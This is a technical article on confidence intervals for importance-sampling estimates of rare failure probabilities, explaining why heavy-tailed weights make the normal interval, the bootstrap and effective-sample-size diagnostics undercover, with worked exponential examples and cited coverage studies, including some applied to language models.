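# Confidence intervals and diagnostics for importance-sampling estimates with heavy-tailed weights

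## Importance sampling and the interval it usually reports

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using random draws from a different one. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, trace its first use to 1950, when physicists wanted to estimate the probability that a nuclear particle penetrates a shield. The method is still typically used for rare events, such as failures that direct simulation hardly ever produces. The tester simulates from a different distribution, under which the failure happens often, then corrects the result for the change. Standard applications include electrical blackouts and the collapse of an insurance company, and several groups have recently applied the method to language models.

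The tester normally computes a confidence interval from the same draws as the estimate. This range should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. With importance sampling, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value, most often by being too low, because a few draws may have nearly all of the weight and the most important ones may not have been drawn yet.

### The cost of counting failures

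In plain Monte Carlo, the tester draws inputs from the distribution that the system will face in use, runs the system on each, and counts the failures, so the estimate needs no correction. Write p for the failure probability and n for the number of draws. The share of failures has a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated experiments) of √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Reducing that fraction to 10% takes roughly 100/p draws (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). At p = 10⁻⁵ this is ten million draws. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for a language model that answers correctly 99.999% of the time. At p = 10⁻⁹ it takes 10¹¹ draws.

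*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives a lower figure for failure rates near 10⁻⁵, hundreds of thousands of draws, but for a less precise estimate. On average, 300,000 draws yield three failures, which places the rate only within a factor of a few. Smaller samples mostly contain no failures. In the paper's running example, a model writes code that compares two secret tokens, and a completion counts as a failure if the comparison could leak information through its timing. Two thousand completions typically contain no failure, which at 95% confidence excludes only rates above about 0.15%.

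### Weighting the draws

Importance sampling starts from two distributions. The target distribution, with density p(x), is the one under which the tester wants the failure probability. (With an argument, p(x) is the density at the input x; p alone remains the failure probability.) The proposal distribution, with density q(x), is the one that the tester actually draws from. Each draw gets an importance weight

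w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

so an input that the proposal makes a thousand times likelier than the target does counts for a thousandth. The weighted failure Z equals w(x) if the input fails and 0 if it does not. Writing E_q for an average over draws from the proposal, the mean of Z is

E_q[Z] = Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x), summed over the failing inputs,

= Σ p(x), summed over the failing inputs, = p.

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. q(x) cancels as long as the proposal can produce every failing input that the target can. The average of n weighted failures, p̂ = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n, is then unbiased, meaning that it averages to exactly p across many repetitions, even if the tester chose the proposal badly.

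A bad choice affects the variance instead. Owen gives an identity that makes the dependence easy to see: the mean of Z² over proposal draws equals p times the average weight of a failure drawn from the *target*. If w̄ is that average weight, then

Var(Z)/p² = w̄/p − 1.

The important quantity is therefore the weight of the failures that would occur in real use. The smallest possible w̄ is p, which the tester would reach by drawing from the target distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give p. Nobody can use this ideal proposal directly, because writing down its density requires knowing p, but it is the one to aim for.

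Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the same variance into two parts. Let r be the share of proposal draws that fail, and let χ² (the chi-square divergence) measure how differently target and proposal spread their probability among the failures, with zero for perfect agreement. Then

Var(Z)/p² = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

Plain Monte Carlo has χ² = 0 and r = p, so all of its variance comes from the first term, the scarcity of failures. If every sample from a proposal fails, failures are no longer scarce, but χ² may still be very large or infinite. A good proposal must therefore make failures more frequent and also keep χ² small, but a tester can directly observe only how often failures occur.

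### The normal interval and its coverage

From the n weighted failures the tester computes the sample variance

s² = Σ (Zᵢ − p̂)² / (n − 1),

the standard error s/√n, and the normal interval p̂ ± 1.96 s/√n. Owen has an example in which all of this goes well. A software project consists of ten tasks with random, exponentially distributed durations, and the question is how probable it is that the whole takes more than 70 days. Owen drew from a proposal that makes the four tasks on the critical path (those whose delay holds up everything else) four times as long on average. From 200,000 draws the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, hence a 95% interval from about 3.13 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.27 × 10⁻⁵. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 1,200 times as many draws for the same precision.

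The interval uses 1.96 because the middle 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws of Z is approximately normal if Z has finite variance. The theorem is a result about the limit as n grows, so it does not establish how large n must be for the approximation to be good enough. The formula also uses s in place of the true standard deviation, which the tester does not know.

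Plain Monte Carlo does not need the approximation. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval. Weighted failures take many different values, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) concludes that binomial bounds therefore do not apply to them.

An interval procedure's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which its interval contains the true value. Coverage is a property of the procedure, since any single interval either contains p or doesn't. A procedure undercovers if only 80% of its "95%" intervals contain the true value, and a single interval may not reveal this. Measuring coverage requires many repetitions and the true value or a good substitute. Kim and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names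 and numbers, took the true failure rate from a billion resampled plain draws, and repeated the importance-sampling estimate on 100 independent sample sets. They reported the settings in which at least 98 of the 100 normal intervals, at a stated level of 99%, contained that rate. This tests coverage directly, but only coarsely, because a procedure with a true coverage of 97% would pass about two times in five.

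### Ordinary and self-normalised estimates

The average p̂ is the ordinary estimator. It requires the actual value of p(x)/q(x), and in much of statistics that is out of reach. In Bayesian work especially, the analyst can often compute the target density only up to an unknown constant. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

p̃ = Σ Zᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the self-normalised estimator, the unknown normalising constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The estimator has a small bias, which vanishes as n grows.

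Estimating a failure probability seldom requires self-normalization, because the tester usually knows both densities, including their normalizing constants. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the target is uniform over all N ways of filling in a problem template, so each has probability 1/N. A language model computes a normalized probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so Yang and colleagues get the weight of a whole output by multiplying the target-to-proposal ratios of its tokens.

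Self-normalising also has drawbacks. Owen shows that the self-normalised estimator's best proposal for a rare event puts half of the draws on inputs that do not fail, and that the estimator's variance cannot approach zero. The relative standard error stays at or above roughly 2/√n. This limit is a minor problem, since 400 draws could bring the error down to about 10%. A more serious problem is that the proposal must now cover everything the target can produce, including inputs that do not fail. If a proposal produces only failures, every Zᵢ equals wᵢ, the two sums are identical, and the self-normalised estimate is 1, whatever the true probability.

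### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy right tail if very large values, though rare, become rarer only slowly as one looks further out. For importance weights the convenient description is a power law: for large t, the probability that a weight W exceeds t falls roughly as

P(W > t) ∝ t^(−1/k).

The exponent contains the tail index k, and a larger k means a heavier tail. Doubling t divides the probability by eight when k = 1/3, by four when k = 0.5, and by only about 2.4 when k = 0.8. Tails that fall faster than any power of t, such as the exponential, have k = 0.

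The index k determines which moments of W are finite, since the mean of Wᵐ is finite only for m below 1/k. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) describe the consequences for the estimate in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. When k is below 1/3, the third moment is finite, and the Berry–Esseen theorem guarantees that the error of the normal approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the variance is still finite and the central limit theorem still holds, but convergence to normality can be slower. From 1/2 up to 1, the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the estimate still converges to the true value but the normal interval is no longer justified. The problem can't be seen from the formula's output, because s² is finite for any finite sample and the formula therefore always produces an interval.

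When k is above 1, even the mean does not exist. Exact importance weights never have k above 1, because their mean under the proposal is at most 1 (the target probabilities add up to 1). Only an estimate of k from a sample can exceed 1.

Weights are heavy-tailed when the proposal has much less density than the target in some region. Owen warns against light-tailed proposals, and Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in the published version of the Pareto paper, describe heavy-tailed weights as routine when the proposal captures some aspect of the target poorly. Only failing inputs contribute to the ordinary estimator, because Z is zero for all others, so the tail that matters is that of Z.

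Long outputs make the problem worse. As Yang and colleagues point out, the weight of a text is a product over its tokens, and modest mismatches accumulate: if the target gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is already about 17,000. Strictly speaking, texts of a fixed length are finite in number, so under a proposal that can produce them all a largest weight exists and every moment is finite. The power law then describes the range of weights that a realistic sample reaches, which is the range that matters in practice. (A tester can also impose a much lower limit by mixing a fixed share of the target distribution into the proposal, which makes it a defensive mixture.)

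### The narrow-proposal example

University of Arizona lecture notes titled *Importance sampling* estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each draw from their proposal is 4 plus an exponential variable with mean 1, so every draw exceeds 4. The weight is largest at 4 and decreases beyond it because the normal density decays faster than the exponential. About 150 draws give a 10% relative standard error, while plain Monte Carlo needs about three million.

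Replace the normal target by an exponential one and the same construction can go badly wrong, in a way that allows exact calculation. Let X be exponential with rate 1, and let the system fail when X > 11.513. Then p = exp(−11.513) = 10⁻⁵. The proposal is 11.513 + Y, where Y is exponential with rate θ. Every draw is a failure. Dividing the target density by the proposal density, and then by p, gives the weighted failure in units of the true answer:

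R = Z/p = (1/θ) · exp((θ − 1)Y).

An estimate is right when its values of R average to 1. Real failures overshoot the threshold by 1 on average, whereas draws from the proposal overshoot it by 1/θ, so a θ above 1 means a proposal that huddles too close to the threshold. The weight grows with the overshoot y as exp((θ − 1)y), and the chance of an overshoot beyond y falls as exp(−θy). Putting the two together for θ above 1,

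P(R > t) = (θt)^(−θ/(θ − 1)) for t ≥ 1/θ.

This is an exact Pareto distribution, a power law from its smallest value upwards, with mean 1 and tail index k = 1 − 1/θ. Its variance is (θ − 1)²/(θ(2 − θ)) for θ < 2 and infinite for θ ≥ 2.

| θ | Tail index k | Smallest R | Median R | Variance of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | infinite |
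| 10/3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.49 | infinite |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | infinite |

At θ = 1 the proposal is ideal and R is constant. At θ = 1.5 the third moment of R is already infinite, but its variance is small enough that 33 draws give a 10% relative standard error. At θ = 5 half of all values of R are below 35% of the true value, and rare, very large values bring the average up to it.

Others have used nearly the same pair of distributions. Vehtari and colleagues chose an exponential target with mean 1 and an exponential proposal with mean 1/3 (θ = 3 in the notation here) because few people would think of them as pathological. Across 100 simulated runs, the ordinary estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) varied the ratio of the two means from 1.3 to 10 and found the ordinary estimator competitive with versions that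 cap the largest values as long as the ratio stayed below 4, or k below 0.75. That comparison concerned only the error of the estimate, which can be tolerable even when the interval around the estimate misses the true value far too often.

Every draw from each of the five proposals in the table produces a failure. The failure rate therefore gives a tester no reason to prefer θ = 1, where one draw is enough, to θ = 5.

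## Why the normal interval covers the truth too rarely

In the narrow-proposal example, a sample of ordinary size often contains too few failures with very large weights, which makes both the estimate and its standard error too small.

### The missing part of the mean

The example allows an exact calculation of how much is missing. A share exp(−y) of real failures overshoot the threshold by more than y. The weights restore the target probabilities, so draws that overshoot by more than y contribute the same share of the mean of R, although the proposal produces them with probability only exp(−θy). Among n draws, the tester can expect one beyond the point where exp(−θy) = 1/n, which is y = ln(n)/θ. Call a draw at that point the typical largest draw. Since 1/θ = 1 − k,

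share of the mean beyond the typical largest draw = exp(−ln(n)/θ) = n^(−(1−k)).

| Tail index k | θ | Share beyond, n = 1,000 | Share beyond, n = 100,000 | Draws that reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 0.3% | 10⁴ |
| 0.7 | 10/3 | 13% | 3% | 5 × 10⁶ |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 10% | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 32% | 10²⁰ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs ten million draws for a 10% standard error. Even with that many draws, a fifth of the mean at k = 0.9 comes from values larger than the typical largest draw.

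Tail indices of this size can arise with ordinary distributions. In *Post-stratified importance sampling*, Yao and Tikhonov (2026) consider a normal target and a normal proposal with the same centre. The weights have infinite variance when the proposal's variance is at most half the target's, which means its standard deviation is at most about 71% of the target's. In this family, k equals 1 minus the ratio of the proposal's variance to the target's, so a proposal with half the target's standard deviation has k = 0.75.

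### Most estimates are too low

The estimate is still unbiased, because unbiasedness concerns the average over all runs. In about 37% of runs, no draw falls beyond the typical largest draw. In most of the others, one or two do, but usually not by much. A few runs contain an enormous draw, and these pull the average up to p. At k = 0.8 and n = 1,000, about 2.4% of runs contain a draw that by itself adds more than p to the estimate.

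For k between 1/2 and 1, the error follows the generalised central limit theorem. As Vehtari and colleagues explain, it shrinks like n^(−(1−k)) instead of 1/√n, and after rescaling it approaches a stable distribution, one of the family of limit laws that replace the normal when the variance is infinite. Because the weights are positive, the limit is the most skewed member of the family, with a long right tail and almost no left tail. A variable with this distribution falls below its mean with probability exactly k. At k = 0.8, about four in five estimates are therefore too low once n is large, and more draws shrink the errors without changing that proportion.

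### The standard error shrinks with the estimate

A low estimate would do little harm if the interval around it were wide. But the tester computes s from the same draws, and for any distribution with a finite third moment

Cov(p̂, s²) = μ₃/n,

where μ₃ = E_q[(Z − p)³]. The third central moment μ₃ is positive when the long tail is on the right, so low estimates tend to come with small standard errors.

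An example with k = 0.8 and n = 1,000 shows the size of the effect. We place the draws at evenly spaced quantiles of R to represent a typical sample, then change only the largest draw. All values below are in units of p.

| Largest R | Runs whose largest R is smaller | Estimate | Standard error | 95% normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26% | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| 87 | 61% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.63 to 1.04 |
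| 400 | 93% | 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.36 to 1.94 |

In the middle row, the largest draw contributes a tenth of the estimate but two thirds of the sum of squares used to compute s. If that draw is smaller, the estimate falls a little and the interval narrows a lot. With the other 999 draws fixed, the interval contains the true value only when the largest R exceeds about 72, which happens in 47% of runs. That is far below 95%, though it is only a rough guide to the coverage because the other draws also vary in a real experiment.

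The interval seldom lies entirely above the true failure probability p. If one draw of size M dominates the sum, the estimate and its standard error are both about M/n, so the interval extends below zero and includes p. Nearly all misses are therefore intervals that lie entirely below p. This is the worse direction for a safety test, because it makes the system look more reliable than it is.

Yao and Tikhonov note more generally that extreme weights dominate the estimated variance even more than the mean, since the variance uses their squares. The blog post *All I need is time, a moment that is mine* (2019) adds that a tester who manages to establish that the variance is finite may still greatly underestimate the error. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance estimate as a diagnostic because it is itself an importance-sampling estimate and is therefore least accurate when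 the tester most needs it. Vehtari and colleagues repeat this warning.

### Finite variance with strong skew

With a lighter tail the normal interval does work eventually, and theory gives a fairly precise idea of when. The relevant quantity is Student's t-statistic,

T = (p̂ − p)/(s/√n),

because the interval contains p exactly when T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If the third moment is finite (k below 1/3), the leading correction to the normal approximation, known as the Edgeworth correction, depends on the skewness γ, which is μ₃ divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Hall and Wang (2004), in *Exact Convergence Rate and Leading Term in Central Limit Theorem*, recover it as a special case of a more general result:

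P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n).

Here Φ and φ are the normal distribution function and density. At x = ±1.96 the correction is about 0.085γ/√n. This raises the chance that the interval lies entirely below p from 2.5% by that amount and lowers the chance that it lies entirely above p equally. To this order the two changes cancel, so total coverage can be close to 95% even when most misses are on the unsafe side, with the interval below p.

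In the narrow-proposal example with θ = 1.25, an interval with balanced errors takes far more draws than an accurate estimate. Here k is 0.2 and the skewness is 4.65. Seven draws are enough for a 10% relative standard error. At 1,000 draws, by the formula, 3.7% of the intervals are still too low and 1.3% too high. About 25,000 draws would bring each of these rates within 0.25 percentage points of 2.5%.

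For k between 1/3 and 1/2, the skewness is infinite and convergence can be extremely slow. Bentkus and Götze proved a Berry–Esseen-type bound for T, which *Berry-Esseen bounds for self-normalized martingales* (2017) restates: if the moment of order 2 + δ is finite, for some δ up to 1, the error of the normal approximation is at most of order n^(−δ/2). Hall and Wang's result gives the exact rate, which is n^(−(1/(2k) − 1)) for a power-law tail with k in this range. To make the error ten times smaller, the tester needs 10,000 times as many draws at k = 0.4 and a billion times as many at k = 0.45, compared with 100 times for a distribution with ordinary skewness. Hall and Wang also trace the leading error to extreme observations, chiefly the largest in the sample, which fits the table above.

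### A finite variance far outside the sample

Knowing that the variance is finite may say little about coverage. If the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5 is changed so that inputs more than 10 beyond the threshold no longer fail, the failure probability drops by less than 0.005%. The weighted failure now has a maximum, so its variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies. But the relative variance is about 7 × 10¹¹, so a 10% standard error would require about 7 × 10¹³ draws. The chance that any of 1,000 draws lands where the two versions of the example differ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so in practice both versions give the same samples, intervals and coverage.

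Vehtari and colleagues describe the same situation in high dimensions, where the bound on the weights can be so large that the estimator behaves as if its variance were infinite. They warn that a heavy-tailed proposal may not prevent this.

Without using the variance, Chatterjee and Diaconis worked out how many draws make a small error likely. The number is roughly exp(D), where D is the average of log w over draws from the *target*. For texts, D grows in proportion to length. If D is 0.05 per token, a text of 200 tokens needs about 22,000 draws and a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. This result is a guide to accuracy but doesn't guarantee coverage, and according to the blog post, D is itself hard to compute.

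### Infinite variance and the t-statistic

The normal interval can work in the limit even when the variance is infinite. Giné, Götze and Mason (1997), in *When is the Student t-statistic asymptotically standard normal?*, proved that T becomes standard normal if and only if the data belong to the domain of attraction of the normal law, meaning that their sums become normal after suitable centring and scaling. A few distributions with infinite variance qualify, including the narrow-proposal example at θ = 2, where k is exactly 0.5, so the coverage of its normal interval approaches 95% as the number of draws n grows. This is of little use in practice, because the error in Hall and Wang's formula falls only like 1/ln(n), so halving it requires squaring the number of draws.

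Above k = 0.5, the interval never becomes valid. Chistyakov and Götze (2004) showed in *Limit distributions of Studentized means* that T still has a limit distribution when the data belong to the domain of attraction of a stable law, but by the theorem of Giné and colleagues that limit is not normal. The error of the estimate and the standard error both shrink like n^(−(1−k)), so the distribution of their ratio stays skewed however large n becomes. For k = 0.8, the rough calculation that gave 47% coverage at 1,000 draws gives 49% as n goes to infinity. The estimate still improves, with 100,000 times as many draws reducing its error tenfold, but the interval narrows at the same rate, so its coverage stays too low.

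Statisticians have long believed that the t-statistic copes well with outliers, and *Saddlepoint approximation for Student's t-statistic with no moment conditions* presents its main result as support for this belief. The paper approximates the distribution of T without requiring finite moments, even for distributions such as the Cauchy, where both the normal limit and the Edgeworth correction fail. The belief has a sound basis, since an outlier raises the numerator and denominator of T together and so cannot make T very large. For importance weights, this protects only against estimates that are too high. The usual problem is that the sample lacks an outlier, which lowers both the estimate and s. The saddlepoint approximation does not solve this problem, because it requires knowing the distribution of the data, including the part of the tail missing from the sample.

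### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails too

A tester may use the bootstrap instead of the normal formula. This method draws n values with replacement from the n observed values, averages them, repeats this many times, and uses the spread of the averages to measure uncertainty. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution of the estimate, so it seems suited to handling skewness.

The bootstrap does not work when the variance is infinite. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the mean then has a random limit as the sample grows. Two testers who drew separate samples from the same proposal would get different bootstrap distributions, however large their samples, and neither would match the true distribution of the error. Knight (1989) gave a second proof in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite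 Variance Case*.

The reason is again the largest draw. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, found that a small number of extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution in these cases. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) explains that repeats of the largest observation can dominate the resampled sums. A resample omits the largest observation about 37% of the time, includes it once about 37% of the time, twice about 18%, and three or more times about 8%. The resampled averages therefore cluster around a few levels, whose spacing depends on the size of that observation. In the middle row of the earlier table, the levels are about 9% of p apart.

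The bootstrap can't recover the part of the mean that comes from values larger than any in the original sample, because no resample can contain such values. It also barely changes the standard error of an average. With enough resamples, the bootstrap standard error equals s/√n times √((n − 1)/n), which is almost the same as the usual s/√n.

The bootstrap, a refinement of the normal interval, needs similar conditions on the tails. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) shows that even a weak form of the method requires finite variance to work for almost every sequence of data. If it need only work with probability approaching one, the data's distribution must be in the domain of attraction of the normal distribution. A popular variant resamples the t-statistic instead of the mean, which often helps with moderate skew, but Mason and Shao (2001), in *Bootstrapping the Student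 t-Statistic*, proved that it needs roughly the same condition. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) uses the bootstrap's failure as a diagnostic, treating a non-normal bootstrap distribution as a sign that the usual limit theory does not apply.

### Coverage in rare-event experiments

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, measured how often the normal interval contains the true value. In one experiment, a random walk takes ten slightly correlated normal steps, and a failure occurs if the running total reaches a fixed level. Reducing the step size σ makes failure rarer. The walk can reach the level at any step, but is most likely to do so at the last. One proposal shifts the steps towards the most likely path that reaches the level at the last step. The other is a mixture of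 ten such shifts, one for each step at which the walk could reach the level. Bai and colleagues computed each interval from 10,000 draws and the coverage from 100,000 repetitions. For the true value, they used a separate run of ten million draws from the mixture.

| σ | Failure probability | Coverage of 95% interval, one shift | Coverage of 95% interval, ten shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.927 | 0.956 |
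| 0.28 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.924 | 0.861 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.895 | 0.964 |
| 0.18 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| 0.14 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.914 | 0.951 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.949 | 0.926 |

With one shift, coverage falls as the event becomes rarer and then recovers. Failures outside the half-space around the most likely failure may explain this. In Bai and colleagues' breakdown, they make up 26% of the failure probability at σ = 0.3 but only 1.3% of the proposal's draws, so on average each has about 14 times the weight of a failure inside the half-space. At σ = 0.2 they make up only 15% of the probability, but they are even rarer in the sample and have about 20 times the weight. As σ falls further, they contribute so little to the total that estimating them poorly no longer matters. Coverage with ten shifts is harder to interpret. It drops from 0.956 to 0.861 between neighbouring values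 of σ for no evident reason, and with 100,000 repetitions chance is not a plausible explanation.

With a shifted normal proposal, every moment of the weights is finite, so infinite variance doesn't cause this shortfall. Skew alone can produce a shortfall this large at 10,000 draws.

A second experiment used a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Bai and colleagues added random noise to each of the 784 pixels of one image and estimated the probability of a wrong answer, again with 10,000 draws per interval. They estimated the true values with ten billion plain draws. With a proposal that shifts towards only the most likely misclassification, coverage was 0.877, 0.885 and 0.874 at failure probabilities of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. A mixture of 100 shifts, which took a week of computation to find, raised coverage to 0.951, 0.945 and 0.933. At the lowest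 failure probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁷, the single shift reached 0.949, but this is weak evidence that coverage recovers, because the reference value there is uncertain by about 5% and the intervals extend only about 7% to either side of the estimate.

Bai and colleagues also tried a wider interval, which multiplies the standard error by 2.96 instead of 1.96 and adds a term that depends on a bound for the main weights. It contained the reference value at least 97.7% of the time in every setting, but it was typically at least 1.5 times as wide as the normal interval.

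The paper is more favourable to importance sampling than these figures might suggest. It argues mainly that variance is too strict a standard. A proposal can have enormous variance because of regions it almost never reaches, and still give good estimates at realistic sample sizes if those regions contribute little to p. The random walk supports this, since estimates from the single shift were mostly within several per cent of those from the mixture. However, the argument depends on the neglected regions contributing little, which the tester may have no way of knowing.

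Bai and colleagues included a case where the random walk can fail in either direction, with each direction accounting for half of the failures, but kept the proposal that shifts in only one. At σ = 0.3 the true probability was 6.45 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate from 10,000 draws was 3.18 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.18 × 10⁻⁴. Fewer than one draw in a million reached the failures in the other direction, so more than 99% of runs of this size would include none of them.

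## Effective sample size and the share of the largest weight

Because the standard error tends to be too small when the estimate is too low, testers often examine the weights as well. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size n_e equals n if all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if one weight dwarfs the rest. Owen motivates the formula with a weighted average of independent measurements that have the same variance σ². If the weights are fixed numbers, this average has variance σ²/n_e, the same as an equally weighted average of n_e measurements. In importance sampling the weights are not fixed, because each random input determines both its own weight and whether the system fails.

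### Where the formula comes from

Kong proposed the measure in a 1992 technical report, as a comparison with plain Monte Carlo. It is meant to be the number of draws from the target that would give the same variance as n weighted draws from the proposal:

n · Var(plain estimate from n draws) / Var(self-normalised estimate from n draws).

The tester knows neither variance, so getting from this ratio to n_e takes several approximations. Kong's report omits the last steps, but *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the whole derivation. For a failure probability, let f be 1 if the input fails and 0 otherwise, and write E_p for an average over draws from the target.

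1. Kong ignores the small bias of the self-normalised estimate and treats the variance as the whole error.
2. The estimate is a ratio of two random sums. Linearising the ratio (the delta method) gives a variance of about E_q[w²(f − p)²]/n, which equals E_p[w(f − p)²]/n.
3. A second approximation replaces the average of this product by the product of the averages, E_p[w] · p(1 − p), as if weight and failure were unrelated. Plain Monte Carlo has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the effective sample size becomes n/E_p[w], which equals n/(1 + Var_q(w)).
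4. Sample averages of w and w² replace the true ones, which gives n_e.

The third step does most of the damage when failures are rare. Let w̄ again be the average weight of a failure drawn from the target, and let ū be the average weight of a target draw that does not fail. Before the third step, n times the variance is

p(1 − p) · [(1 − p)w̄ + pū],

and after it

p(1 − p) · [pw̄ + (1 − p)ū].

The approximation swaps the two averages. At p = 10⁻⁵, the factor 0.99999 should multiply the average weight of failures, but n_e applies it to the average weight of inputs that do not fail. The variance of the ordinary estimator does not depend on ū. Kong, Liu and Wong conceded in 1994 that the omitted term is not guaranteed to be small, but they liked the formula because it does not involve f.

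Elvira and colleagues note that, because of these shortcuts, the formula always gives a value between 1 and n, whereas the quantity it approximates is zero when the variance is infinite and exceeds n when the proposal works better than the target. In Owen's project-scheduling example, the 200,000 draws had an n_e of about 7,470, which suggests that the weighting wasted 96% of them. But they estimated the failure probability about as accurately as 240 million draws from the target would have.

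The formula also uses only the weights, not the inputs. Some algorithms resample their draws in proportion to weight and then set all weights equal, which resets n_e to n even if the sample now consists of n copies of one input.

The error can go in either direction. Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution from normal proposals. When the proposal had the wrong centre, n_e was too high, and the error grew with the shift. When the proposal had the right centre but the wrong width, n_e was sometimes too low, so a low value does not prove that an estimate is bad. If the proposal equals the target, n_e equals n however rare the failure is, so a million draws that contain only three failures have an effective sample size of one million.

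### Counting only the failures

Take ten draws, nine with weight 1 and one with weight 21. The weights add up to 30 and their squares to 450, so n_e = 900/450 = 2. The heavy draw has 70% of the total weight, but whether this matters depends on which draws fail. Owen has a version for this purpose that replaces each wᵢ by wᵢ|fᵢ|, which for a failure probability is the weighted failure Zᵢ:

n_f = (ΣZᵢ)² / ΣZᵢ².

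| Draws that fail | n_e | n_f | Largest share of the weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine light draws | 2 | 9 | 11% |
| All ten | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| The heavy draw and three light ones | 2 | 1.3 | 88% |

The case in the first row is common in rare-event work. A proposal aimed at failures seldom produces typical inputs, so any typical input it does draw has a large weight. That input adds nothing to the ordinary importance-sampling estimate, so the low n_e is a false alarm. In the last row, n_e overstates the estimate's reliability, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one draw.

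Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, compared the two versions on a system in which the same input sometimes causes a failure and sometimes does not. The input X was exponential with mean 1, and the output was exponential with mean 1/X. An output above 1 counted as a failure, so the overall failure probability was 0.5. They used a pilot sample to estimate how often each input causes a failure, then used a proposal that favoured inputs with high failure rates. They repeated each estimate 10,000 times, with 1,000 draws each time.

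When they fitted a model of the correct form to the pilot sample, the estimates were always good, yet n_e was sometimes close to 1. A likely reason is that the largest weights belong to large inputs, which seldom fail. When they used a flexible regression instead, some estimates of this probability exceeded 1, and an n_f close to 1 identified estimates that were far from the truth. This is good evidence for preferring n_f to n_e, although the event was not rare. But an n_f close to 1 indicates that the sample contains a failure with a huge weight, and the more common problem is a sample with no such failure.

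Moreover, n_f is the reported standard error in another form. A little algebra gives

(s/√n)/p̂ = √( n/(n − 1) · (1/n_f − 1/n) ),

which is about 1/√n_f when n_f is much smaller than n. An n_f of 100 therefore means a reported relative standard error of about 10%. It can't serve as a separate check on that standard error.

### Large values from bad samples

In the narrow-proposal example every draw fails, so n_e and n_f are equal. Replacing the sums in the formula with their expected values gives the population value, n/E_q[R²] = nθ(2 − θ). This is 0.75n at θ = 1.5, 0.36n at θ = 1.8, and zero for θ ≥ 2, where the variance is infinite. The value computed from a sample is always at least 1, and usually far more. The table uses the same typical sample as before, with draws at evenly spaced quantiles of R.

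| θ | Tail index k | Population value, n = 1,000 | Value in a typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 750 | 790 |
| 1.8 | 0.44 | 360 | 570 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 440 |
| 10/3 | 0.7 | 0 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 60 |

The calculation is circular in the same way as the variance estimate, because most of the mean of R² comes from draws missing from the sample. The formula can also rank samples in the wrong order. In the previous section's samples at θ = 5, the one whose largest R is 40 has an effective sample size of 111 and an interval that misses the true value, while the one whose largest R is 400 has an effective sample size of 8 and an interval that contains it.

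A fixed threshold does not help either, because the effective sample size keeps growing with n. At θ = 5 it rises from 60 at 1,000 draws to about 470 at 100,000. The ratio to n does fall, from 6% to 0.5%, and Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021), in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, point out that for their own version it should fall to zero when the variance is infinite. At θ = 2, however, the ratio is still 25% after a million draws, which few testers would find alarming. (The k-hat diagnostic estimates the tail index directly.)

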